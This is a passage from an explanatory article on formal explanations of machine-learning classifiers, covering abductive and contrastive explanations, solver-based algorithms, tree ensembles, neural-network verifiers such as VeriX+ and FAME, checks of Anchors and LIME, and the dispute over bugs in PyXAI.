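It uses a second solver to record which rows of the table are still open. This solver picks an open row, and the oracle decides whether the row's free features can change the prediction. If they can, deletion shrinks them to a contrastive explanation. The program then rules out every row that frees all the members of that explanation. If they cannot, deletion shrinks the fixed features to an abductive explanation, and the program rules out every row that fixes all of its members. Here is one possible run on the loan:

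| Free features in the chosen row | Refusal possible? | Explanation found | Rows ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, job, collateral | yes | contrastive: {job, collateral} | job and collateral both free |
| income, job | yes | contrastive: {income} | income free |
| job | no | abductive: {income, collateral} | income and collateral both fixed |
| collateral | no | abductive: {income, job} | income and job both fixed |

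No open row is left, so the list is complete. If the solver had tended to choose rows with few free features, the abductive explanations would have come first.

The duality between the two kinds of set and the idea of computing conflicts only when they are needed come from diagnosis. Reiter's 1987 paper gives a procedure that calls a theorem prover for a new conflict whenever the search for diagnoses requires one, and Marques-Silva lists it among the alternatives to MARCO. The other ideas came mostly from the analysis of inconsistent constraints. John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks used deletion in 1991 to find why a set of linear inequalities had no solution, although Marques-Silva traces the idea to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors see it in 19th-century works. The smallest-set loop and MARCO both come from research on minimal unsatisfiable subsets. Because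 abductive explanations are such subsets, an explanation program can reuse both methods almost unchanged.

### Models that need no solver

The computing time depends on the model. For some families of models, a program can answer the question for each row in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For others the question is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method and few computer scientists expect one.

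Decision trees belong to the easy group. Suppose the bank writes its loan rule as a tree that tests income first, then job, then collateral. Two paths end in refusal. The applicant's income blocks the path for people without an income. The applicant's job and collateral each block the path for people who have an income but no job or collateral. Opening a path requires freeing every feature that blocks it, so the contrastive explanations are the two blocking sets, {income} and {job, collateral}.

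The method works for any tree, provided the program discards each blocking set that contains another. In the tic-tac-toe tree of the previous section, with the squares numbered 1 to 5, the blocking sets are {3}, {5} and {2, 5}, and the program discards {2, 5} because it contains {5}. A tree has one path per leaf, so the program can compute all its contrastive explanations in polynomial time. Any minimal hitting set of them is an abductive explanation, and finding one is also quick.

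*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews earlier results showing that finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree, but finding a smallest contrastive one takes only polynomial time. For neural networks, finding a smallest contrastive explanation is already NP-hard, and finding a smallest abductive one is harder still. Most practical programs therefore compute minimal sets rather than smallest ones.

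A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature's value never lowers the class, as in the student-grade rule. Checking whether a set of fixed features is sufficient then takes only two tests, one with every free feature at its lowest value and one with every free feature at its highest. If both inputs get the same class, so does every input between them. Marques-Silva gives the example of a student who gets an A with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 0 for the project. With the quiz free, the lowest possible score is 6.5, a C, so the quiz must stay fixed. With the exam free instead, the lowest score is 3.5, an E, so the exam must stay fixed too. Freeing the homework and then the project leaves the lowest score at 9, still an A. The explanation is therefore {quiz, exam}, and finding it took eight evaluations of the grading rule.

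Naive Bayes classifiers are easier still, because each feature contributes separately to the result. With two classes, the sign of the summed contributions determines the class. Freeing a feature can reduce the winning class's lead by at most a known amount, whatever the other features' values. A program can therefore free features in order, starting with those that can reduce the lead least, and stop just before the lead could run out. The features still fixed form a smallest abductive explanation, found in polynomial time. Marques-Silva adds that a program can list all the abductive explanations of such a classifier with polynomial delay between one and the next.

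The approach also works for systems that nobody trained, such as finite automata. A finite automaton reads a word one character at a time, moves from state to state, and then accepts or rejects the word. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, treat each position in the word as a feature. One of their automata accepts the word "bbbbb". The third letter is enough to explain this, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in the middle. Following the automaton's steps suggests a different reason, the first two letters, since they already lead to an accepting state. They also prove that some automata need exponentially many states even though all their explanations are short, so an explanation can be far easier to read than the automaton itself.

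### Random forests and boosted trees

Many widely used classifiers combine a large number of decision trees. In a random forest, each tree votes for a class. In boosted trees, each tree adds a positive or negative number to one class's score, and the class with the highest score wins. The path method doesn't work for these models because another class can win through many different combinations of paths in different trees.

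Izza and colleagues illustrate this with six boosted trees that sort iris flowers into three species, two trees for each species. One flower has a petal length of 1.4 and scores 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica. If only the petal length stays fixed, the setosa score cannot change, because the setosa trees test nothing else. The virginica score cannot change either, and the versicolor score can rise only to 0.641, which is still below setosa's. The petal length is therefore sufficient for the setosa prediction, and it is the only abductive explanation.

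For a large ensemble, an oracle has to find the rival class's best case. A petal length can be any number, but the trees test only whether it lies below certain thresholds. The six iris trees use four thresholds for petal length, so the oracle needs to consider only five intervals. Early encodings compared the scores using linear constraints, which slowed the solvers down. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues used a MaxSAT solver for this comparison. For each rival, the solver maximizes the rival's score minus the winner's, subject to the structure of the trees and the fixed features. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the fixed features are sufficient. For the iris, the two maxima are about −0.08 and −1.14.

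These problems are hard in theory. Confirming that a set is an abductive explanation requires showing that it is sufficient and that every member is needed. One counterexample per member proves that every member is needed, but sufficiency has no comparably short proof. Problems that combine these two types of claim form a class called Dᵖ, and confirming an abductive explanation for a random forest is among the hardest problems in that class.

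These hardness results concern the worst case, though. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and by 2022 Marques-Silva had reported explanations for random forests of about the size commonly used, with thousands of nodes. Izza and colleagues have since developed a single logical encoding for forests with simple votes, forests with weighted votes and boosted trees. They report that it often outperforms SMT-based methods, and it can also be used to find smallest explanations.

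Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, timed the MaxSAT method on a laptop. On 21 tabular datasets, where an ensemble had about 400 distinct paths on average, one abductive explanation took 0.72 seconds on average and at most 14 seconds. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the ensembles had 10,000 to 15,000 paths, and the runs that finished within two hours took about 63 minutes on average.

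Hu and colleagues propose replacing the trees with rule ensembles, in which each rule adds to a class's score when its conditions hold. They also round the scores to one or two decimal places so that an ordinary SAT solver can compute the explanations. With one decimal place, an MNIST explanation takes 24 seconds on average, but the rounding lowers the rule ensembles' accuracy by two to five percentage points. With two decimal places, the accuracy hardly changes, but the average time rises to about 18 minutes.

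Their results suggest a simpler remedy, which they do not emphasize. Rounding the scores of the original tree ensembles to one decimal place cut the average time from 63 minutes to under two and a half and changed the accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who already uses boosted trees could do this without switching to rules. The guarantee then applies to the rounded model, so the bank would have to use that model for its decisions.

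For ensembles, checking whether a feature appears in at least one explanation of a decision is harder than finding one explanation. A regulator may want to know this about a sensitive feature, such as an applicant's sex. The check takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but for tree ensembles and neural networks it is at least as hard as a class of problems thought to lie beyond NP. But in his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva describes a method for random forests that calls a SAT solver repeatedly and is orders of magnitude faster than giving the whole question to a more powerful type of solver.

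### Neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva's survey shows how a MILP solver can reason about a network with just one neuron. The network has two inputs that can be 0 or 1, computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and predicts class 1 if the neuron's output is positive. For the input (1, 0), changing x₁ to 0 makes the sum −0.5 and changes the class, while changing x₂ to 1 makes the sum 1.5 and leaves the class the same. The abductive explanation is {x₁} because keeping x₁ at 1 is enough to guarantee class 1.

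In the translation, the neuron gets an extra variable that records whether the sum is positive, because the output follows a different formula in each case. A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Solvers can rule out many of them early, but the number still grows too quickly for large networks.

In 2022 Marques-Silva put the limit for explaining neural networks at a few tens of neurons. In a 2026 talk he said there had been "no observable improvements" since the first experiments in 2019. He was referring to explanations that hold over the whole input space. Researchers have made progress since 2019 by computing explanations that need not hold over all of it.

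### Explanations that hold within a distance

A **distance-restricted explanation** is an abductive explanation whose guarantee covers only inputs close to the instance. If ε is the largest change allowed in any feature, a set X is sufficient when

∀x: (|xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

As before, the explanation is a minimal set with this property. Other distance measures are possible, but the experiments on FAME described below use this one.

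The choice of ε can change the explanation. The small network from the discussion of space explanations takes three inputs between 0 and 4 and assigns (1, 1, 3) to the first class. With ε = 1, no permitted change affects the prediction, so the explanation is the empty set. With ε = 1.5, at least one input must be fixed to guarantee the prediction, and any one of the three is enough. Over the whole input space, at least two must be fixed, and any two are enough.

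An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one but gets a different class. A network is robust at an instance, for a given ε, if no adversarial example lies within that distance. The empty set of features is then a sufficient explanation. More generally, a set of features is sufficient if every adversarial example within ε changes at least one of them, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of features that an attacker could change to get a different class.

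Because of this connection, explanation programs can use existing robustness verifiers as the oracle, and deletion proceeds as before. But deletion needs a call for each of an image's hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the calls become harder as more pixels are free to vary.

VeriX, which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system of this kind. The order in which it tried the pixels strongly affected the running time and the size of the result. Its successor, VeriX+, uses better orders and a binary search that can free a whole group of pixels with one call. However, choosing a good order depends on knowing which pixels are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

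### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, make each call faster by replacing the network with a smaller one. Their method merges neurons that behave similarly and keeps track of the resulting error. For each class, the smaller network therefore outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range stays above all the others, the prediction is also safe in the original network.

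When the ranges overlap, the smaller network is inconclusive. The program then takes a possible counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the class changes, the feature must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This is abstraction refinement, an established technique for verifying hardware and software.

In one of their examples, a network with three inputs predicts class 2. With only the third input fixed, the smaller network gives a range of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the prediction stays the same. After the program splits one neuron off from the merged group, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap. This proves that the third input is sufficient for the prediction, without using the full network.

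The procedure ends with the same explanation that deletion on the original network would have found. Bassan and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of objects and animals) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs):

| Images | Deletion, original network | With abstraction refinement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

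These are average times for one explanation, so even the faster method needed almost three hours for a traffic sign. Stopping at any point still gives a sufficient set of fixed pixels, though it may not be minimal. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the faster method had reduced the explanation to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

They also tested two methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling inputs, without proving that the sets are sufficient. Anchors took about a second per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The other method, SIS, did no better on sufficiency. On MNIST it took 323 seconds, longer than abstraction refinement, which does prove sufficiency.

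### Freeing many features at once

The loan shows why a program cannot simply test all the features in parallel and free every one that passes. Freeing the job alone is safe, and so is freeing the collateral alone, but freeing both allows a refusal. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, found a way to free features in batches that takes such combinations into account. (The name stands for "formal abstract minimal explanations".)

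FAME uses a verifier that computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score could exceed the predicted class's score. Each feature has its own maximum effect in this bound, and these effects add up, much as in a naive Bayes classifier. Suppose the bound shows a rival at least 3 points behind when all features are fixed, and that freeing three features could add at most 1, 1.5 and 2 points. The program can safely free the first two together, because they add at most 2.5 points, but not all three, because they could add up to 4.5.

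With several rival classes, each feature uses part of several such budgets, and finding the largest safe batch is NP-hard. FAME builds the batch greedily, each time adding the feature whose largest share of any one budget is smallest. In a single round, this was about ten times faster than an exact solver, and its explanations were at most about nine features larger on average.

The bounds become loose when many features can vary. FAME therefore first computes tighter bounds that hold when at most a set number of features change at once, and uses them to free a batch of no more than that many features. It then recalculates the bounds with those features free and looks for another batch. When it finds no more, it tests the remaining features one at a time. The result is sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to the approximate bounds. To get a truly minimal explanation, FAME can pass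 the result to VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on two types of network, fully connected ones and convolutional ones, which process an image in small overlapping patches. They set ε to 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, and they averaged only over images at which the network was not robust, since the others have empty explanations. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the time to compute it:

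| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times faster on the last. On the fully connected GTSRB network, its explanations were about 19 features larger than those of VeriX+, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations". A single greedy round on that network left only 243 features, far fewer than the full procedure did.

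The final step with VeriX+ removed an average of eight or nine features from the MNIST convolutional explanations and fewer than one from the others, so FAME's approximate result was usually close to minimal. On the convolutional GTSRB network, however, this step took most of the running time. VeriX+ alone also returns minimal sets, but they were larger in three cases out of four. Neither program searches for a smallest set, and processing the features in a different order can produce a different minimal set.

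The times in this table are not comparable with those of Bassan and colleagues, who used different networks and a different verifier.

### How large a network?

Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network from a verification competition. It is a residual network, meaning that some connections skip layers. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, and they describe exact methods as intractable at this scale. The explanations are therefore sufficient within the chosen distance but minimal only relative to the approximate bounds, which loosen as networks get deeper.

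There is much less to report for language models. Bassan and colleagues list language among the possible extensions of their method, but all three benchmarks in their main experiments consist of images. Boumazouza and colleagues note that their bounds can handle discrete features, which text would require, but they also tested only on images. Both methods depend on verifiers, which Bassan and colleagues acknowledge are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

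## What does a minimal set guarantee, and what does it leave out?

One abductive explanation for the applicant with an income, a job and collateral is {income, job}. It guarantees that this classifier approves every applicant who has an income and a job. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized": a program computes them from one instance, but they hold for all inputs. (A distance-restricted explanation holds only up to the chosen distance.)

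Two people with opposite decisions can therefore never share an abductive explanation, because the guarantee gives the same class to everyone who matches the explanation's feature values. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) describes an invented bank whose explanations lack this property. The bank refuses Clive a loan because he is between 30 and 45 and earns 50K to 70K. His friend Bessie then tells him that the bank approved her loan for the same reasons.

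An abductive explanation guarantees only what the classifier will predict. In *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026) computed such explanations for a model that predicts sudden death in patients with a parasitic heart disease. For one high-risk patient, the explanation consists of three heart measurements. Any patient with the same three values would also get the prediction "high risk", but the explanation does not show whether such patients really die suddenly. In cross-validation, about a fifth of the model's high-risk predictions were wrong on average, and abductive explanations of wrong predictions carry the same guarantee as those of correct ones.

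The guarantee also gives no information about how the model computes. It depends only on which class the model assigns to each input, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs have identical explanations.

A contrastive explanation guarantees less. Some of the other values may leave the class unchanged, as with the dolphin's length, and the applicant may be unable to reach one that changes it.

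### Exact checks of heuristic explanations

Many popular explanation programs offer no such guarantee. Anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018, is the closest to abductive explanation, because it also looks for a set of feature values that is enough for the prediction. It builds a rule from some of the instance's values, samples inputs that satisfy the rule and runs the model on them. It accepts the rule if a large enough share of the samples, such as 95%, get the same class as the instance, so the rule may have exceptions. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) calls such methods "model-agnostic", meaning that they ignore the model's internals and work from training data and an estimate of how inputs are distributed. Anchors can therefore explain any model that someone can run.

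LIME, an earlier method by the same three researchers, fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior near the instance and reports the features with the most weight.

One oracle call is enough to check whether an explanation from either program is sufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) demonstrate the check in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, using a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this by four properties: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. But a toad in the same dataset has all four properties, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

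This model has only seven trees, each testing one feature, so the source of the error is easy to find. The model never tests hair or teeth, so half of the Anchors rule is irrelevant to it. It does test for a tail, and it classifies the toad as an amphibian because the toad has none. An abductive explanation for the pit viper has six parts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

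Ignatiev and colleagues then checked the explanations for every distinct record in five datasets, using boosted trees. The table gives the share of explanations that were not sufficient, followed by the average number of features in an Anchors explanation and in a minimal sufficient one:

| Dataset | Prediction | Anchors insufficient | LIME insufficient | Size, Anchors | Size, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
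| Adult | income above $50,000 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | loan turns bad | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | reoffending after prison | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | reoffending | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German | credit risk | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures are from 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. An explanation failed the check if its rule had even one exception among all possible inputs, whereas Anchors allows exceptions by design. The 99.7% figure therefore means that almost every rule had at least one exception, not that most people who satisfied a rule got a different decision. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev go too far when they cite it in 2022 as the frequency of cases like Bessie and Clive's, because the check searched for any conflicting input, not for a second person who had received the same explanation.

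Chagas and colleagues measured how often explanations fail. For each of their 120 patients, they kept the values in the explanation, randomized the others 100 times and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Anchors averaged 84.7% for low-risk patients and 74.3% for high-risk ones, with an average of 2.0 and 3.6 features respectively. The abductive explanations scored 100% for both groups, with an average of 6.3 and 3.9 features. LIME scored about 98%, but with ten features per explanation, a number the user has to choose in advance.

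Anchors rules in this study were mostly right but failed more often than a doctor would probably want. For low-risk patients, a guarantee required about four extra features.

### Reading a reason off a decision tree

Some researchers prefer models that need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, such as small decision trees and lists of rules. With a tree, the explanation for a prediction could be the path the instance follows.

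But a path may include conditions that the prediction does not need, as happens in the tic-tac-toe tree and in the tree that tests income, then job, then collateral. In the second tree, an applicant with an income and collateral but no job follows the path "income, no job, collateral" to an approval. Someone who reads this path as the reason for the approval would conclude that being out of work helped. The only abductive explanation is {income, collateral}.

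A path in a decision tree can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. Suppose a bank accepts any one of 20 documents as proof of address, and its tree tests for them one at a time. A customer who has only the last document follows a path with 20 tests, although that document alone is sufficient. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) report that unnecessary conditions often appear in more than 80% of a tree's paths, even when a state-of-the-art program learned the tree. In *No silver bullet* (2023), they extend the argument to lists and sets of rules, and conclude that people usually won't be able to find the shorter explanation by inspection and will need a program to find it.

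McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, accept in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) that paths can be redundant, and they propose a remedy. They are mainly concerned that several trees can represent the same classifier. For example, a bank that requires both an income and a job can test either one first. If an applicant has no job and has left the income blank, the bank can refuse at once using the tree that tests the job first, but it cannot get past the first test in the other tree. McTavish and colleagues therefore convert the whole tree into a shortest formula, a list of alternative combinations of conditions. No combination contains an unnecessary condition, and the order of the tests no longer matters.

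Different trees often represent the same classifier. For a dataset on reoffending, an average of 12,785 trees were nearly as good as the best one, but they represented only 2,135 different classifiers. For a dataset on shopping coupons, 666 trees represented 55 classifiers. Abductive explanations avoid this problem because they are the same for all trees that represent the same classifier.

In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove that the 1950s method McTavish and colleagues use to shorten the formula takes exponential time and memory on some trees. A classifier can also have several shortest formulas, so the method may wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ unless the program makes its choices in the same way each time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give polynomial-time algorithms for comparing trees, explaining predictions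 and handling missing values. McTavish and colleagues had argued that their method is fast enough when trees are small, so the exponential worst case may rarely arise for the small trees that Rudin recommends.

The evidence supports the conclusion that a path is often a poor explanation, but not Marques-Silva's broader claim, in his 2026 talk, that proposals to use interpretable models have been "largely discredited". He equates interpretability with short explanations that contain nothing superfluous, a definition he chose because he knew of no rigorous one. Someone might instead want a tree so that an auditor can inspect the whole rule, which is still possible when paths are redundant. *No silver bullet* also gives a reason to prefer such models, because programs can compute exact explanations for them efficiently. A bank could use a tree and give its customers computed explanations instead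 of paths.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A common objection to abductive explanations is that the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. In the loan example, these include applicants who have a job but no income. Suppose that no such person exists. Two of the eight possible applicants then drop out, and the results for two rows of the loan table change:

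| Fixed features | Free features | All inputs | Possible inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | income, job, collateral | refusal possible | refusal possible |
| income | job, collateral | refusal possible | refusal possible |
| job | income, collateral | refusal possible | **always approved** |
| collateral | income, job | refusal possible | refusal possible |
| job, collateral | income | refusal possible | **always approved** |
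| income, job | collateral | always approved | always approved |
| income, collateral | job | always approved | always approved |
| income, job, collateral | none | always approved | always approved |

The job alone is now sufficient, because anyone who has a job also has an income. The abductive explanations become {job} and {income, collateral}. The contrastive ones become {income, job} and {job, collateral}. Income is no longer a contrastive explanation by itself, since this applicant could not lose the income and keep the job.

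If C(x) means that input x is possible, a set X is sufficient under the constraint when

∀x: (C(x) and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

For a contrastive explanation, the changed input must also satisfy C. In diagnostic terms, the constraint is one more sentence in the system description, so the explanations of each kind are still the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind.

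A constraint that rules out some inputs leaves fewer to check, so the features in an abductive explanation remain sufficient and some may become unnecessary. A contrastive explanation may need more features, because a change that used to be enough may now require a second change to keep the input possible.

Some constraints follow from the model's own tests. If a tree tests whether age is above 30 and whether it is above 5, the first condition implies the second. Domain experts can supply others. PyXAI, a library that computes explanations for tree-based models, has accepted such knowledge as "theories" since version 1.0.0. Its *Release Notes* describe theories as a way to avoid impossible explanations. Programs can also extract rules from data, an approach Jinqiang Yu and colleagues used in 2023.

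Constraints need not make the computation harder in principle. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) proves that missing feature values leave the complexity of computing an explanation unchanged, and proves a similar result for constraints. In its main example, a decision tree for diagnosing dengue fever lacks a patient's temperature and one of the blood counts. Two outcomes remain possible, "likely" and "very likely", and the program can explain why the result must be one of them.

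A false constraint is more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose the program assumes that everyone with a job has an income, and so reports that {job} guarantees approval. The bank's classifier would still refuse someone on unpaid leave, who has a job but no income. If the constraint is true but the program lacks it, {income, job} is still a correct guarantee, only longer than necessary. The omission does harm the contrastive explanations, because {income} then describes a change that nobody could make.

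Learned constraints carry this risk because a rule with no exceptions in the data may have exceptions elsewhere. If none of the bank's past applicants was on unpaid leave, a program would learn that everyone with a job has an income.

Even a true constraint changes what an explanation describes. The classifier requires an income, but the explanation {job} does not show this, because it combines the classifier's rule with a fact about the labor market. That may suit an applicant, but a regulator who wants to know which features the classifier relies on might prefer an explanation computed without the constraint.

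The objection also applies to the 2019 results. Ignatiev and colleagues searched the entire input space, so some of the exceptions they found may be impossible combinations of feature values. The failure rates for realistic inputs could therefore be lower, though some exceptions, such as the toad, are real.

### Explanations from a sample

All the explanations so far require a logical description of the model. An outsider may not have one, and for a very large network the reasoning may take too long. One can instead collect a sample of inputs with the model's outputs and apply the same definitions to the sample alone. A set of features is then sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features got the same class.

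Suppose an auditor has four of the bank's decisions:

| Income | Job | Collateral | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approved |
| yes | yes | no | approved |
| yes | no | no | refused |
| no | no | no | refused |

For the first applicant, the sample-based abductive explanations are {job} and {collateral}, because everyone in the sample with a job or collateral got the loan. Neither is sufficient for the real classifier, which also requires an income. Adding one record of a refused applicant with a job and collateral but no income would refute both explanations.

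Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, write that such explanations lack monotonicity and coherence. Explanations are monotonic if they remain valid as the sample grows, and coherent if explanations for different classes never apply to the same input. In the auditor's sample, "has collateral" explains an approval and "has no income" explains a refusal, so both explanations apply to a person with collateral and no income. This is the same problem as Bessie and Clive's, and it occurs here even though the method uses exact logic.

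Contrastive explanations drawn from a sample are more reliable: they are never false, though they may not be minimal. If a refused applicant in the sample differs from the first applicant only in job and collateral, then changing those two features can change the decision. Changing the job alone might also be enough, but the sample could lack an applicant who differs only in that feature.

Mencía and colleagues propose a stricter kind of abductive explanation, which they derive by "consensus", an operation from propositional logic. The first two applicants in the sample differ only in collateral, and the bank approved both. Collateral therefore makes no difference for someone with an income and a job, and the program can merge the two records into {income, job}. It can then merge the results in the same way. To drop a feature with more than two values, it needs a matching record or explanation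 for every value.

An explanation obtained this way holds for the real classifier, because the sample contains every input it covers. Mencía and colleagues prove that these are the only sample-based explanations that stay valid however the sample grows. They are also the only ones that hold for every classifier consistent with the sample. A program can check such an explanation by counting. If the free features have 2, 2 and 3 possible values, the sample must contain all 12 matching inputs, each with the right class. Finding a smallest explanation of this kind takes polynomial time, whereas finding a smallest ordinary sample-based explanation is NP-hard.

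This guarantee makes the explanations large, because leaving ten yes-or-no features free requires 1,024 matching records. In a dataset of 59 animals with 16 features, the smallest explanation for any animal had 14 features. In a dataset of 3,196 chess positions with 36 yes-or-no features, the smallest had 31. No method with the same guarantee could do much better on the chess positions, where at most 11 features can be left free because freeing 12 would require 4,096 records. The explanations were short only in a dataset of cars that contained all 1,728 possible inputs, where the smallest for each car averaged 2.1 of six features. The method also requires dividing numerical features into a finite number of ranges.

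Someone who can run the model on new inputs can test whether a feature belongs to every abductive explanation by changing that feature alone to each of its other values and seeing whether the output changes. For a yes-or-no feature, this takes one run, however large the model is.

### Faults in the explainers

A program can contain mistakes even when the algorithm it implements has been proved correct. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues wrote in *PyXAI* that their library ensures faithful explanations because it works from the model itself. Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva reported in a November 2025 case study, *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, that many of the library's explanations were wrong or not minimal.

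PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* and admitted one fault. PyXAI did not correctly handle tied votes among the trees of a two-class random forest, so some of its explanations were insufficient. The developers consider such cases infrequent and have corrected the error.

PyXAI's developers attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions that the trees test, such as "age above 5", while Huang and colleagues used the instance's exact values. In the developers' example, a model approves a medicine for patients who are over 5 and either no older than 30 or not vaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the exact-value definition gives a single abductive explanation, {age}, because everyone aged exactly 25 is approved. PyXAI gives two, "over 5 and no older than 30" and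 "over 5 and not vaccinated". Huang and colleagues would count the second as not minimal, because it includes vaccination when age alone is enough.

The developers have a good case. Their first explanation covers every age from just over 5 to 30, while the exact-value version covers only one age. The difference is larger for the cardiac model, where one of the three values in the high-risk patient's explanation is a count of 11,094. Few other patients will have exactly that count, so the guarantee applies to almost nobody else. The definition of an abductive explanation doesn't require exact values, and Marques-Silva notes that researchers have generalized it to other conditions.

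The dispute over some contrastive explanations was about constraints. PyXAI's developers maintain that it avoids the errors when it is set to take into account how the trees' conditions are logically connected, "as it should be". A user who overlooks this setting may therefore get a wrong answer from a program that is meant to guarantee correct ones.

A later fault arose when XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, changed how it stores the starting value that it adds to every score. According to its release notes, PyXAI then produced incorrect predictions and explanations with versions of XGBoost newer than 1.7.3, until version 2.0.0 fixed the problem. Chagas and colleagues had a similar difficulty with another explainer, XReason, whose public version works only with an old version of XGBoost, so they wrote their own. The theory predicts a score of 100% for any correct program,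 so their score of 100% is best understood as their code passing a test.

One way to rule out such faults is to prove the program correct. Aurélie Hurault and Marques-Silva did this in 2023 for monotonic classifiers. They used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the algorithms, and then extracted a working explainer from the proofs. But monotonic classifiers are among the easiest to explain, and in 2026 Marques-Silva said only that there was "some work" on certification.

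For harder models, one could check each answer instead of the whole program. Confirming sufficiency is the hard part, but many SAT solvers can produce a proof that a second, simpler program checks. The proof covers only the logical formula, which may not match the model. If the formula resolves tied votes differently from the forest, the explanation can be wrong even if the proof is correct. Detecting this error requires comparing the formula's predictions with those of the model that the bank or hospital runs.

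## Which of the many minimal sets should a user be shown?

Suppose a classifier has eleven yes-or-no features and predicts whichever answer the majority of them have. If all eleven are "yes", any six are enough to guarantee the prediction "yes", but no five are, so each of the 462 sets of six features is an abductive explanation. Changing the prediction requires changing six features to "no", so the same 462 sets are also the contrastive explanations. All the abductive explanations are equally correct and long, yet two of them can have only one feature in common.

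### Counts on real models

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, counted the explanations of trees learned from 90 datasets. Their features are the yes-or-no conditions that a tree tests, such as "age above 30". The table gives medians for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Abductive explanations | Conditions in one | Contrastive explanations | Conditions in one |
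|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 16 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 14 | 54 | 3 |
| Spambase (junk email) | 15,712 | 15 | 50 | 2 |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 14,849,376 | 19 | 62 | 3 |
| Lending | about 459 trillion | 16 | 157 | 3 |

One MNIST image had 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations. The contrastive explanations are far fewer and shorter, and by duality they determine all the abductive ones, so a list of 54 short sets can contain the same information as a list of 10,387 long ones.

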